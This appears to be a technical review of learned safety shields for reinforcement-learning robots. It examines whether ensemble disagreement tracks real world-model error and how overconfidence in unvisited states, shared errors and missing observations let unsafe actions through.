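The first experiments used Gaussian processes on Pendulum and Cartpole. Each agent explored for ten episodes, then used what it had learned to plan for the real task. ActSafe incurred no safety cost during exploration. OPAX, an exploration method with no safety mechanism, violated the constraints, and so did a version of ActSafe that planned with the average prediction and ignored uncertainty. That version was otherwise the same algorithm, which is good evidence that ActSafe's pessimism prevented the violations. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the other two. Both tasks have only a few state variables and smooth dynamics, which suits a Gaussian process.

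For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of $M$ RSSMs, so the only plausible environments are the $M$ members. The proof applies only if one member matches the real dynamics exactly, so it gives no guarantee here. Disagreement between the members still makes the agent more cautious, but only experiments can show how well this works.

This version also starts without a safe policy. As and colleagues consider it impractical to guarantee safety with a randomly initialised network, so they allow every agent 200,000 steps of data collection, less than 5% of all the data, during which violations do not count. This may be reasonable for a robot that can practise in a supervised area, but the accidents that the theorem would rule out from the first episode can happen then.

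After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than the comparison methods on image-based Safety Gym tasks, averaged over ten seeds. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method with the same first author, but had a much lower safety cost. On three harder tasks that give a reward only at the goal, it did far better than an agent that pursued reward alone, and it exceeded the cost limit only once. Pessimism based on an ensemble can therefore reduce violations even though the proof does not cover it. However, these tasks resemble the warm-up data, so the results do not show whether the ensemble would make the agent cautious enough in situations missing from that data.

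## Does ensemble spread track the model's real error?

A shield that relies on ensemble spread needs the spread to be large where the model is wrong. No theorem guarantees this for neural networks, so researchers compare predictions with real outcomes. In most of these tests, spread ranked errors fairly well near the training data, but it could badly understate their size. It could also stop tracking error for unfamiliar actions or over long rollouts in a latent world model.

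### Four ways to measure it

Coverage measures how often outcomes fall within a model's predicted intervals. Suppose a model predicts that a robot will travel 1 metre, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. If the errors are Gaussian and the model is calibrated, intervals of one standard deviation either side of the prediction (here 0.8 to 1.2 metres) contain the outcome about 68% of the time, and intervals of two standard deviations contain it about 95% of the time. Lower coverage means the model is overconfident.

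A reliability diagram groups predicted violation risks into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and shows how often a violation followed in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed frequency across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of cases by spread matches their ranking by error. It is 1 if the rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated, and it ignores whether the spread has the right size. OOD detection scores measure how well spread flags unfamiliar cases. The most common one, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case has a larger spread than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

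A shield can do well on one of these measures and still block no unsafe actions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 state–action pairs are unsafe. A shield that predicts a 1% risk for every pair is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 1% of the pairs are unsafe. It blocks none of them at a 10% threshold. The table compares it with two shields that single out the same 200 pairs, which include all 100 unsafe ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), so lower is better.

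| Predicted risk | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Unsafe pairs blocked | Safe pairs blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% for every pair | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% for the 200 pairs, 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.995 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% for the 200 pairs, 0% for the rest | 0.009 | 0.0091 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |

The shield that predicts 5% ranks the pairs as well as the one that predicts 50%, but its risk estimates are ten times too low and it blocks nothing. Its ECE is still below one percentage point because 98% of its predictions are correct. A shield therefore needs both a good ranking and a correct scale in the few places where the hazards are.

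Average coverage can hide the same problem. If a robot spends 99% of its time in familiar corridors with 68.5% coverage and 1% on a wet ramp with 5% coverage, overall coverage is still about 68%. *CondUQ* (2026) reports uneven errors in a latent world model that predicts how a T-shaped object moves when an agent pushes it. The errors in predicted orientation differ clearly between groups of cases, so a single error distribution would be wrong for some of them.

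### The case for ensembles

Networks trained on the same data can make different predictions where data are missing, as they tended to do in the sine-curve test by Chua and colleagues.

Early comparisons also favoured ensembles. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed ensembles of neural networks, or deep ensembles, as a simple way to estimate uncertainty. According to *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021), deep ensembles generally outperform variational Bayesian methods, which approximate a probability distribution over a single network's weights. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on increasingly distorted or unfamiliar data. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, but every method's calibration got worse as the data moved further from the training set.

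### Errors that members share

The main objection to ensembles is that spread can only reveal errors on which the members differ. Let the error of member $k$ be

$$e_k=c+u_k,$$

where $c$ is an error that all members share and $u_k$ is that member's own. Suppose these parts are independent, have mean zero and have variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$. The variance of the members' predictions is then $\sigma_u^2$ on average, while the expected squared error of their average prediction is

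$$\sigma_c^2+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{K}.$$

An ensemble with a larger spread can have a smaller error. If five members share an error of 10 centimetres and have individual errors of 2, the spread is about 2 centimetres, but the average prediction is typically off by 10. If they share no error and have individual errors of 10 centimetres, the spread is 10, but the average prediction is typically off by only 4.5.

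*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives a similar result for ensembles of judges that score responses, concluding that the judges' scores cannot reveal a shared error without an outside reference or further assumptions. Members of a dynamics ensemble can share errors because they usually have the same architecture and learn from the same recordings. A faulty sensor or a hazard missing from those recordings therefore causes errors in all of them.

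Spread may also differ from the uncertainty in a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of beliefs that the data justify given some prior assumptions. Suppose a model estimates a robot's mean stopping distance from 25 measurements, each with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. With a vague prior, the posterior has a standard deviation of about $20/\sqrt{25}=4$ centimetres. Five least-squares fits with different random starting values all converge to the same average, so their spread is zero. If each member instead trains on a bootstrap sample, the spread is about 4 centimetres, which matches the posterior. For large neural networks, neither method is guaranteed to match the posterior.

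Larger networks can make the problem worse. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports an "epistemic uncertainty collapse", where measured epistemic uncertainty falls as models become more complex. He proposes that this happens because a large network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones. Averaging over the smaller networks reduces the differences between large ones, just as it reduces $\sigma_u$. With 100 independent sub-models inside each member, the individual errors of 2 centimetres in the earlier example would shrink to 0.2 centimetres, but the shared error of 10 centimetres would remain.

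Kirsch found the collapse in deliberately built ensembles of ensembles and similar behaviour in wider networks, from simple ones to modern image classifiers. He recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting a large model into different sub-models. A fall in spread is not a fault if the error falls as well, so a shield's designer has to compare spread with error after every change of network size.

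Abe and colleagues (2022) question whether disagreement makes ensembles useful. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, they show that a single larger classifier can match an ensemble's robustness and uncertainty estimates, and that diversity among members does little to help detect unfamiliar inputs. They studied classification, where a single network already gives a probability for each class. A dynamics model that predicts one next state gives no such probabilities, so the result may only partly apply to it.

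Randomised prior functions, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2018, are a partial answer to the problem of members that agree too readily. Each member is the sum of a trained network $g_k$ and a fixed random network $p_k$:

$$f_k(x)=g_k(x)+\beta p_k(x).$$

Training adjusts $g_k$ until the sum fits the data, which cancels the differences between the random networks where data exist. Far from the data, those differences remain, so the members disagree. But the amount of disagreement there depends on the designer's choice of $\beta$, not on the size of the real error. Errors from faulty or missing data also remain.

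### A test on simulated robots

Lu and colleagues compared spread with true error in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. These agents often train inside a learned model, with their reward penalized where the model is uncertain. They examined six formulas for that penalty on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

In one test, they trained an ensemble on data from one policy and measured its errors on data from others. In a harder test, they trained policies inside the model with no penalty and selected those whose returns the model overestimated most. They then loaded these policies' imagined states and actions into the real simulator to see what would have happened next. The table gives Spearman correlations between the penalty and the squared error for five of the formulas, averaged over all datasets and 12 seeds.

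| Penalty | HalfCheetah: other policies' data | HalfCheetah: exploited model | Hopper: other policies' data | Hopper: exploited model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise distance | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Maximum predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

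The total standard deviation, which combines disagreement with predicted noise, tracked the model's real error best throughout. On HalfCheetah, its correlation with that error fell from 0.82 to 0.61 once policies exploited the model's mistakes. A shield faces similar conditions when the policy it checks has trained in the shield's own model, as in latent shielding and AMBS. Two of the five formulas were close to useless on HalfCheetah, so the choice of formula also matters.

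Lu and colleagues then used the penalties as alarms for unusually large errors. For the largest 1% of errors, the total standard deviation had a high AUC of 0.93, but its average precision was only 0.25. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different sensitivities, so roughly three alarms in four were false. This is the base-rate problem again, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when 99% of the steps are ordinary.

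The penalties were better at detecting error than at detecting distance from the training data. The total standard deviation had an AUC of 0.90 for detecting the 10% of steps with the largest errors and 0.79 for detecting the 10% farthest from the data. This is not necessarily a weakness, since a model can be accurate far from its data, but a low spread does not mean that the agent is close to the training data.

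No ensemble size was best overall. Whether adding members improved or reduced the correlation depended on the robot, the data and the penalty. Penalties based on a maximum also changed in scale as the ensemble grew, much more than the total standard deviation did. A threshold chosen for such a penalty with five members may therefore be wrong for ten.

Errors came in spikes rather than growing steadily along a rollout. Spikes became more likely over a longer horizon, and the model could return to realistic states after one. However, the replay test restarts the simulator from each imagined state, so it measures only the error of the next step. A shield also needs an estimate of how far an imagined robot has drifted from where the real one would be after the same actions.

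### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

These simulators are deterministic, so they have no aleatoric uncertainty. Yet the maximum predicted variance, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, ranked errors almost as well as the distance between members' means did. The networks had evidently learned to predict a large variance where their own predictions were poor. The variance formula splits the total into an aleatoric term and an epistemic term, but those labels are accurate only if the networks have learned the real noise correctly.

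There may also be a third kind, model inadequacy, which Abbas and colleagues distinguished in 2020 from random noise and uncertainty about parameters. A model is inadequate when no setting of its parameters fits the real dynamics. For example, if the networks in an ensemble are too small to represent the sharp edge between a dry floor and a wet one, then even with unlimited data they all blur the edge in the same way, so the spread falls to zero while the error remains.

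An implementation detail can also ruin the separation. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined RWM-U, a learned simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D that penalises disagreement among five predictors. RWM-U's developers took its low predicted variance as a sign that the environment had little randomness. Singh traced it to the training loss instead. The code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the real outcome $y$, which on average gives

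$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2.$$

This loss is always smallest at $\sigma=0$, however noisy the environment is. On artificial data with known noise, the predicted standard deviation settled at about 1/22 of the true value. With the Gaussian likelihood that Chua and colleagues used, it came within 2% of the true value on average. Shields that compare disagreement with predicted noise, as UPSi does, would be especially sensitive to this mistake. If the predicted noise fell to nearly zero but some disagreement remained, UPSi would classify almost every state as uncertain.

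### Right order, wrong size

RWM-U penalises a policy using only the standard deviation of the members' means, not the predicted variance. Singh compared this spread with the released model's errors on ten recorded episodes, which provide 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps.

Over the first 100 predicted steps, or two seconds of movement, the Spearman correlation between spread and error was 0.90. Errors tend to grow along a rollout, so a simple step counter would also rank them to some extent, but the spread did better than the counter at every horizon from eight steps on.

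The spread was much too small to use as a shield's safety margin around the robot. Intervals of one standard deviation contained 16% of outcomes at the first step and 4.6% over 100 steps, compared with 68% for a calibrated model. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times larger at the first step, 31 times larger over 100 steps and 42 times larger over 368 steps, so no single correction factor can fix it.

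Some of the shortfall exists at the first step, before errors can accumulate. One likely reason is that the five predictors share a recurrent trunk. Each has 89% of its parameters in common with the others, so they cannot disagree about information the trunk does not pass on.

The rest develops during the rollout. At every step, the released code feeds the average prediction back into the shared trunk, so the spread at step 100 reflects one step from a common history, not 100 steps of separate predictions. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. This supports keeping one member per rollout, as TS∞ does in PETS. Plan2Explore's small networks also share a single rollout and have the same weakness.

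Separately trained networks had somewhat better coverage, but it was still too low. Singh trained three independent networks on each of five splits of the data and tested them on the held-out episodes. With each network predicting from its own previous predictions, they reached 48% coverage over 100 steps, compared with 42% for five-member ensembles with a shared trunk. The independent networks also had more parameters in total, which could explain part of the difference.

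All of this evidence comes from one independent researcher, one robot and one gait. The recordings are simulated, and nobody has documented which of them the released model was trained on. The held-out episodes differ from the training data only in the robot's commanded speed and direction, so the test covers familiar behaviour, where an ensemble should do best.

Singh's follow-up study, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), uses the same uncertainty measurements and also tests other warning signals. One check measures how quickly two nearly identical simulated states move apart, and another tests whether predicted joint angles change as the predicted joint speeds imply. Both ranked some groups of simulators well, but neither worked as an alarm while a simulator was running.

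### Latent world models under unfamiliar actions

Tests on latent world models are more relevant to shields that use camera images. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) trained five predictors from different random starting weights on top of the same frozen image encoder. The study used Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and compared the predictors' disagreement with the error in predicted image features.

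The Spearman correlation between ensemble disagreement and the model's real error was 0.68 when actions came from the task policy, but 0.03 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.08) when actions were random. In a further experiment, the correlation weakened when the starting situation became less familiar, and also when only the later actions did. Disagreement therefore tracked error near the training data but gave almost no information about it under random actions, where a shield would need it more.

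A natural fix is to combine disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. Vakalis gave the two equal weight, and the combination ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone for these five predictors. She then applied the same formula to two other kinds of world model.

| World model | Disagreement alone | Disagreement and distance | Distance alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
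| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

The combination was slightly worse for both, so a correction that works for one architecture needs a new test before use on another. Disagreement itself was also much more informative for TD-MPC2 than for LeWorldModel. All these figures are rank correlations on one task, so they don't measure whether the spread is the right size.

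### Disagreement that fades during a Dreamer rollout

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the shields by He et al. and by Goodall and Belardinelli. They trained RSSMs on four simulated control tasks, with five seeds per task. For each RSSM, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state, much like the ensemble in Plan2Explore.

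They then selected starting states with very low or very high disagreement and let the RSSM imagine 50 steps from each. A separate decoder translated the latent states into body positions. They ran the same actions in the real simulator to compare the imagined movement with the real one.

Disagreement was high at the beginning of rollouts from unfamiliar states, as it should be. It then fell quickly to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the error in body position kept growing. In rollouts from familiar states, disagreement stayed low throughout, even though the error also grew. The results were similar for the original RSSM and the version with discrete latent variables used in later Dreamer agents.

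Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the RSSM pulls its imagined future towards situations that were common in training. In the earlier example of a wet ramp, the imagined robot would soon be back in a familiar corridor, where the networks agree. By contrast, when an ensemble of models that predict physical states was tested on HalfCheetah from an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable but its uncertainty stayed high, which at least gives a warning.

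When the RSSM started from unfamiliar states, its errors were high at first but fell if it received the real image at every step. A shield has no real images during its look-ahead. The RSSMs also overestimated reward in rollouts without images, perhaps because the situations common in training were also the rewarding ones.

The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence for fading disagreement. It comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and Berger and colleagues call the attractor an observation rather than a definitive finding. They also used disagreement to choose the unfamiliar starting states, so the experiment leaves out the states most dangerous for a shield, which are unfamiliar ones on which the networks agreed from the start.

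If ensemble disagreement generally fades over a rollout, a shield should give the most weight to disagreement in the first few steps. Taking the highest value over a long rollout would preserve an early warning that averaging would dilute. Neither method helps if disagreement is low from the start.

Liu, Peng and colleagues take a more favourable view in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, treating disagreement as a practical sign of where a DreamerV3 model is reliable. During training, they discard imagined rollouts in which too many steps have unusually high disagreement for their position in the rollout. They also reward the agent for exploring states with high disagreement.

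In a driving simulator, Liu and colleagues' agent travelled an average of 502 metres, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, and earned 27% more reward. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, but nearly equal per metre. These results show that disagreement can help an agent learn, but not that it tracks error or makes driving safer. A filter can improve training by removing only some of the bad rollouts, while a shield may need to catch every dangerous one.

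### Recalibration after training

One repair is recalibration, which corrects the model's stated uncertainty without changing the model itself. If outcomes in held-out data fall below the model's predicted 10th percentile 25% of the time, recalibration treats that value as the 25th percentile instead. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik et al., 2019) applied this method to dynamics models. The correction holds only for situations like those in the held-out data, not for unvisited states.

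Singh tried a simpler correction for RWM-U, with a separate multiplier for each prediction horizon. He fitted the multipliers on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth. Coverage at one standard deviation came within 10 percentage points of the 68% target at every horizon. At two standard deviations, coverage over 100 steps was 84% instead of 95%, because very large errors, the ones it is most important for a safety margin to cover, were more common than they would be under a Gaussian distribution.

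The results were less consistent for models that Singh trained himself and tested on unseen episodes. Average coverage over 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly on target. But when he checked each multiplier separately on individual episodes and horizons, only 72 of 180 combinations were calibrated. The average was good because intervals that were too wide in some cases offset intervals that were too narrow in others. The unseen episodes also showed the same robot walking with the same gait, so the test does not cover unvisited states more broadly.

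Multiplying every spread at that horizon by the same factor also leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. It can correct a margin that is too small everywhere, but it cannot reveal a hazard that the ensemble misses because all its members agree.

### Training for better uncertainty

Other repairs change the training. *Learning to Be Uncertain* (Wan, Gan and Zhan, 2026) introduces HAUWM, a world model that learns from videos without recorded actions. It uses a probabilistic ensemble to predict frames at randomly chosen distances into the future, and its loss encourages the predicted variance to grow with that distance. This addresses the problem Singh found in RWM-U, where the spread did not grow with the error.

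After fine-tuning, HAUWM outperformed earlier methods on three sets of simulated control tasks. This is only indirect evidence of better uncertainty estimates, and it does not establish that the variance is right in unvisited states. A shield also needs variance that grows faster where the model is worse, and growth with the prediction horizon alone does not show this. A step counter also grows with the horizon, but it grows at the same rate in a familiar corridor and on a wet ramp.

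A more direct approach is to train the model with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to an honest probability. The Brier score is one example. If an event has probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The second term does not depend on the prediction, so the score is lowest when $q=p$. By contrast, the loss in RWM-U always favours zero variance.

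Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, use scoring rules of this kind to train C³, a method for estimating uncertainty in models that generate video of a robot's future. These models can have billions of parameters, so an ensemble would take too much compute. C³ instead adds a network that takes the video model's internal features as input. For each small part of the generated video, this network predicts the probability that the error in the latent representation is below a chosen limit.

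Mei and colleagues trained C³ on recordings of a real robot arm and tested it on held-out recordings from the same dataset. All three versions had low calibration errors, but their confidence was only weakly related to actual error. The correlation was −0.37 for a version with one fixed error limit and −0.17 for a version that accepts any limit (more negative is better). A low average calibration error is easier to achieve when most cases are alike, as in the base-rate example, and Mei and colleagues note that most parts of the generated videos had very small errors.

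Mei and colleagues also tested C³ outside its training data. They recorded 50 new runs on a real robot, ten for each of five changes: new backgrounds, different lighting, extra clutter, new target objects and an altered gripper. In the examples they show, the low-confidence regions match visible mistakes such as invented or distorted objects. They conclude that the estimates remain calibrated under these conditions, but say that the theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution. Most of the changes affected what the camera saw, not how the robot moved. For example, they attached towels and soft toys to the gripper, but chose light ones to keep the robot's dynamics almost the same.

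## How does overconfidence in unvisited states let unsafe actions through?

A learned shield can accept a dangerous action even when each of its parts seems to work normally. Suppose the warehouse robot, running a shield like AMBS, has just reached the entrance of the only corridor it has never visited. A wet ramp lies beyond the entrance, and the real chance of a crash there within 30 steps is 50%.

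The task policy proposes driving forward. The encoder learned from images of dry floors, so it maps the camera image to a latent state close to those of familiar corridors. The world model samples what usually followed such states in its training data, which is an uneventful drive across a dry floor. The cost head predicts almost no cost, which is correct for those imagined states because dry corridors are safe. All 512 rollouts start from the same latent state and use the same model, so nearly all of them pass, and the shield accepts the action. The mistake happens in the encoder or in the first few predicted steps, and after that the shield evaluates only latent states that look ordinary.

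This kind of substitution also happens in large world models. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated control tasks. When the model reconstructed one unfamiliar maze, it put the agent and the goal in the right places but used the walls of a maze from its training data. A shield would then check the agent's route against the wrong walls. Hansen and Wang mapped the data for four tasks and found that their signal for such errors was strongest in rarely visited places, especially at the edge of the visited area.

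### The car that jumps to safety

Seo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Dubins car, a simplified vehicle that drives forward at constant speed and can only steer. It must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. Its world model learned from recorded images and steering commands, but no recording shows the car entering the rectangle. When the model predicts the result of a sequence of actions that leads into the rectangle, the predicted car suddenly jumps out of it to a safe place.

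A real car could not jump like this. In Seo and colleagues' experiments, it travels at 1 metre per second with 20 steps per second, so it moves 5 centimetres per step. But a classifier that examines one latent state at a time cannot detect the jump, because the car looks familiar and safe at its new position. The safety filter therefore rates a collision course as safe. Seo and colleagues add that such optimistic predictions can also hide hazards the model has learned, for instance if the imagined car jumps away before it reaches one.

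### Why more rollouts do not help

Suppose the model estimates the risk on the ramp at 0.1% when the true risk is 50%. A batch of 512 rollouts then contains about half a predicted violation on average, compared with about 256 if the rollouts came from the real ramp. About 60% of batches contain no predicted violations. AMBS allows up to five violations per batch, so it would reject the action only about once in 60,000 checks.

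Running a hundred times as many rollouts would narrow the estimate to 0.1% give or take 0.014 percentage points, but it would still be wrong. The estimate can be far off even when the model's error at each step is small, since a crash risk of 2.3% per step compounds to 50% over 30 steps.

Differences between samples from a single model can still help detect prediction errors. Hansen and Wang predict the next latent state several times with different random noise and use the variance as a warning signal. On 9,000 held-out sequences, higher variance tended to go with larger errors. However, those sequences came from the tasks the model had trained on. The signal works only if the samples spread out where the model is wrong, and they don't on the wet ramp, where every sample shows a dry floor.

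### Why an ensemble can accept the same action

An ensemble helps only if its members extrapolate differently, and networks with the same architecture and training data may not. Suppose the robot has driven on slopes of up to 5 degrees and slipped sideways by 0.2 centimetres per degree. Five networks learn this relationship and extend it to a 15-degree ramp, predicting slips of 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.0 centimetres. But on the ramp the tyres lose their grip and the robot slides 40 centimetres. The predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.06 centimetres, yet they are about 37 centimetres too low. Even a shield that uses the most pessimistic member would plan for a slip of only 3.1 centimetres.

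Cao and Bansal (2026) produced a similar failure with the Dubins car in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories and then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement in the ensemble, measured with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, stayed low everywhere, including in the zone, because the ensemble had learned the old dynamics from plenty of data. In their example, the existing filters they tested, including the uncertainty-aware filter by Seo and colleagues, let the car hit an obstacle.

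Another of these filters compares its safety critic with the critic's own training target and becomes stricter when the two differ. Cao and Bansal point out that both quantities come from the same world model, so they can match even when both are wrong. The gap between the predicted and the observed latent state grew in the slippery zone, but a shield can measure that gap only after the car has entered it.

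### Checking the transition as well as the state

In the case of the jumping car, a shield can catch the error by checking whether the combination of state and action before the jump appears in the training data. The data never shows a car at the edge of the rectangle steering inwards, even though the latent state after the jump is familiar.

Seo and colleagues tested this on a version of the task where the car must stay within a horizontal band. The 1,000 training trajectories never left the band, so the model had no examples of failure. They trained safety filters with three OOD detectors and compared the results with the exact solution, which they could compute for this simple car. Two of the detectors estimate how common an input is in the training data, and the third measures ensemble disagreement.

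| Detector | Input | Unsafe states classified as unsafe | Safe states classified as safe |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Density estimate | Latent state | 56% | 99% |
| Density estimate | Latent state and action | 87% | 98% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Latent state and action | 95% | 93% |

Adding the action to the density estimate reduced the share of unsafe states that passed as safe from 44% to 13%, with almost no increase in false alarms. This supports the explanation that unfamiliar situations turn into familiar latent states. The warning may last only one step, though, because once the latent state is familiar, every later transition can look normal. A transition check also gives no warning in the slippery zone, where the state and the action are both familiar and only the result has changed.

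### A policy drawn to the model's mistakes

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that whether the training data cover a situation depends on the actions the agent chooses as well as the environments it encounters. A policy trained inside a model chooses actions by their predicted results, so it tends to pick actions whose results the model overestimates.

This happens even when the model has no overall bias. Consider ten routes that each carry a real risk of 10%, and a model whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest estimate will be about 5.4%, or about 2.5% if there are 100 routes. The backup policy in AMBS is directly exposed to this effect because it is trained to minimise predicted cost. The shield then selects further, because the dangerous actions it accepts are those whose risk the model underestimates.

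Model error is the usual explanation for such failures, but Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found another cause that remains even with a perfect model. They studied agents that learn from fixed recordings and train on short imagined rollouts of $k$ steps, each starting from a recorded state. The agent learns a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward it can expect after action $a$ in state $s$, through the update

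$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')).$$

Each update to the value of a state $s$ uses the current value of the next state $s'$. Some states, called "edge-of-reach" states, can appear only at the last step of a rollout, whatever the policy does. Training uses their values to update other states but never updates them. If these values start out too high, the error spreads to earlier states and the policy learns to move toward the edge-of-reach states.

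For example, suppose every recording ends at the same line on a warehouse floor, and each rollout has ten steps of 10 centimetres. The robot can then reach a point 1 metre past the line only on the last step. If there is a drop at that point and the network's initial value for it happens to be high, no rollout will continue from there and correct the value.

Sims and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the learned model with the real simulator and changing nothing else. Performance should have improved if model error were the whole problem, but the normalised score of a leading method fell from 88 to 7 on one dataset for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and from 107 to 17 on the corresponding dataset for Hopper. On HalfCheetah it hardly changed. Methods of this type penalise uncertainty about the model, so the penalty disappears when the model is perfect. Sims and colleagues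 conclude that the penalty had been keeping agents away from edge-of-reach states by accident.

They also built a simple two-dimensional environment in which the policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Correcting the values at 0.4% of states solved the problem. The correction changed nothing else, so its success is strong evidence for their explanation, at least in that environment.

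The study did not cover shields, but AMBS has a similar structure. Its policies also train on 15-step rollouts, and its shield relies on the safety critics at the last step. If training reaches a state only at the last step of a rollout, the critics' cost estimate for that state may never have been corrected. The problem is probably milder in AMBS because the agent keeps collecting new starting states, but it does not collect them in places the shield makes it avoid. Sims and colleagues propose training several value functions and using the most pessimistic estimate. AMBS does the opposite when it takes the lower of two cost estimates.

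### A shield that removes its own training data

A shield that works well prevents the accidents its model would learn from. The agent may already have made what He and colleagues call the "necessary sacrifice" of visiting unsafe states, but those examples become an ever smaller part of the data.

If 500 of an agent's first 10,000 steps are violations and the shield then prevents all violations for another 990,000 steps, the share of violations in the stored data falls from 5% to 0.05%. In the grid world of He and colleagues, a training batch has 50 sequences of 50 steps. If the algorithm samples evenly from all stored data, the average batch would contain 125 violations after the first 10,000 steps and about one after a million. He and colleagues count each violation three times in the loss, but that makes up for little of the hundredfold drop. After a million steps, a classifier that labelled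 every state safe would be 99.95% accurate on the stored data.

In another Dubins-car test by Seo and colleagues, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle. In 1,000 training trajectories, an expert controller steered away whenever the car came close to the unsafe region and acted randomly elsewhere, much as an exploring agent with a perfect shield would. Another 50 trajectories consisted of random actions and could include collisions. A latent safety filter that was trained on this data and ignored model uncertainty classified some unsafe states as safe, even though the obstacle was a known hazard.

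### Hazards missing from the observations

More data of the same kind cannot help if the observations do not reveal the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* demonstrates this with a real robot arm. In one task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax exceeds 72°C. The safety filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both an ordinary colour camera and an infrared camera, but it failed in 85% of trials with the colour camera alone.

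The filter with only a colour camera tended to intervene before the wax overheated. Its main problem was the backup policy, which usually left the pan on the hotplate. The world model had wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat even if the pan was lifted, so the policy had not learned that lifting helps. When the researchers also trained the model to reconstruct infrared images, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials while still using only the colour camera. It still could not measure the temperature, and it intervened earlier than the filter with both cameras.

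In the other task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill only once it happens. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model that used only the camera put the risk below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with an added touch sensor did so only once. Some of the low estimates may have been reasonable, since half the bottles in the training data were empty and a bottle that has been tilted without spilling is more likely to be empty. A shield that relied on those estimates would still have allowed the spills. Ensemble disagreement is unlikely to give a warning here, because the scene is familiar and every member lacks the same information.

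A world model's latent state can also omit a hazard that is visible in the image. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a maze with a movable block. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. A filter that used the world model's latent state treated both scenes the same way in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

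If a safe scene and an unsafe one have the same latent state, any filter that uses only that state must be wrong about one of them. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little, and the resulting filter distinguished only 10% of the pairs. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels distinguished 86%. Latent shielding also trains its world model with safety labels, but that model learns to reconstruct images, unlike the one in this experiment, so it might keep more information about the block.

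### When the shield blocks too much

Changing the threshold cannot separate scenes that the filter does not distinguish, so stopping more dangerous actions means blocking more safe ones. Mootz and colleagues set the thresholds of their filters so that each accepted about 2% of dangerous actions overall. The filter on the world model's latent state still accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, and it rejected 30% of safe actions. With this filter, the ball reached only 39% of the reachable goals, compared with 72% without a filter. The filter with the separate encoder accepted only 3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, and the ball again reached 72% of the goals.

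An untrained shield can be even more restrictive, like the earlier classifier that starts out labelling every state unsafe. When a shield misses a hazard, the resulting violation at least becomes a training example, but when it blocks a safe action, the agent never takes the action and nobody learns that it was safe.

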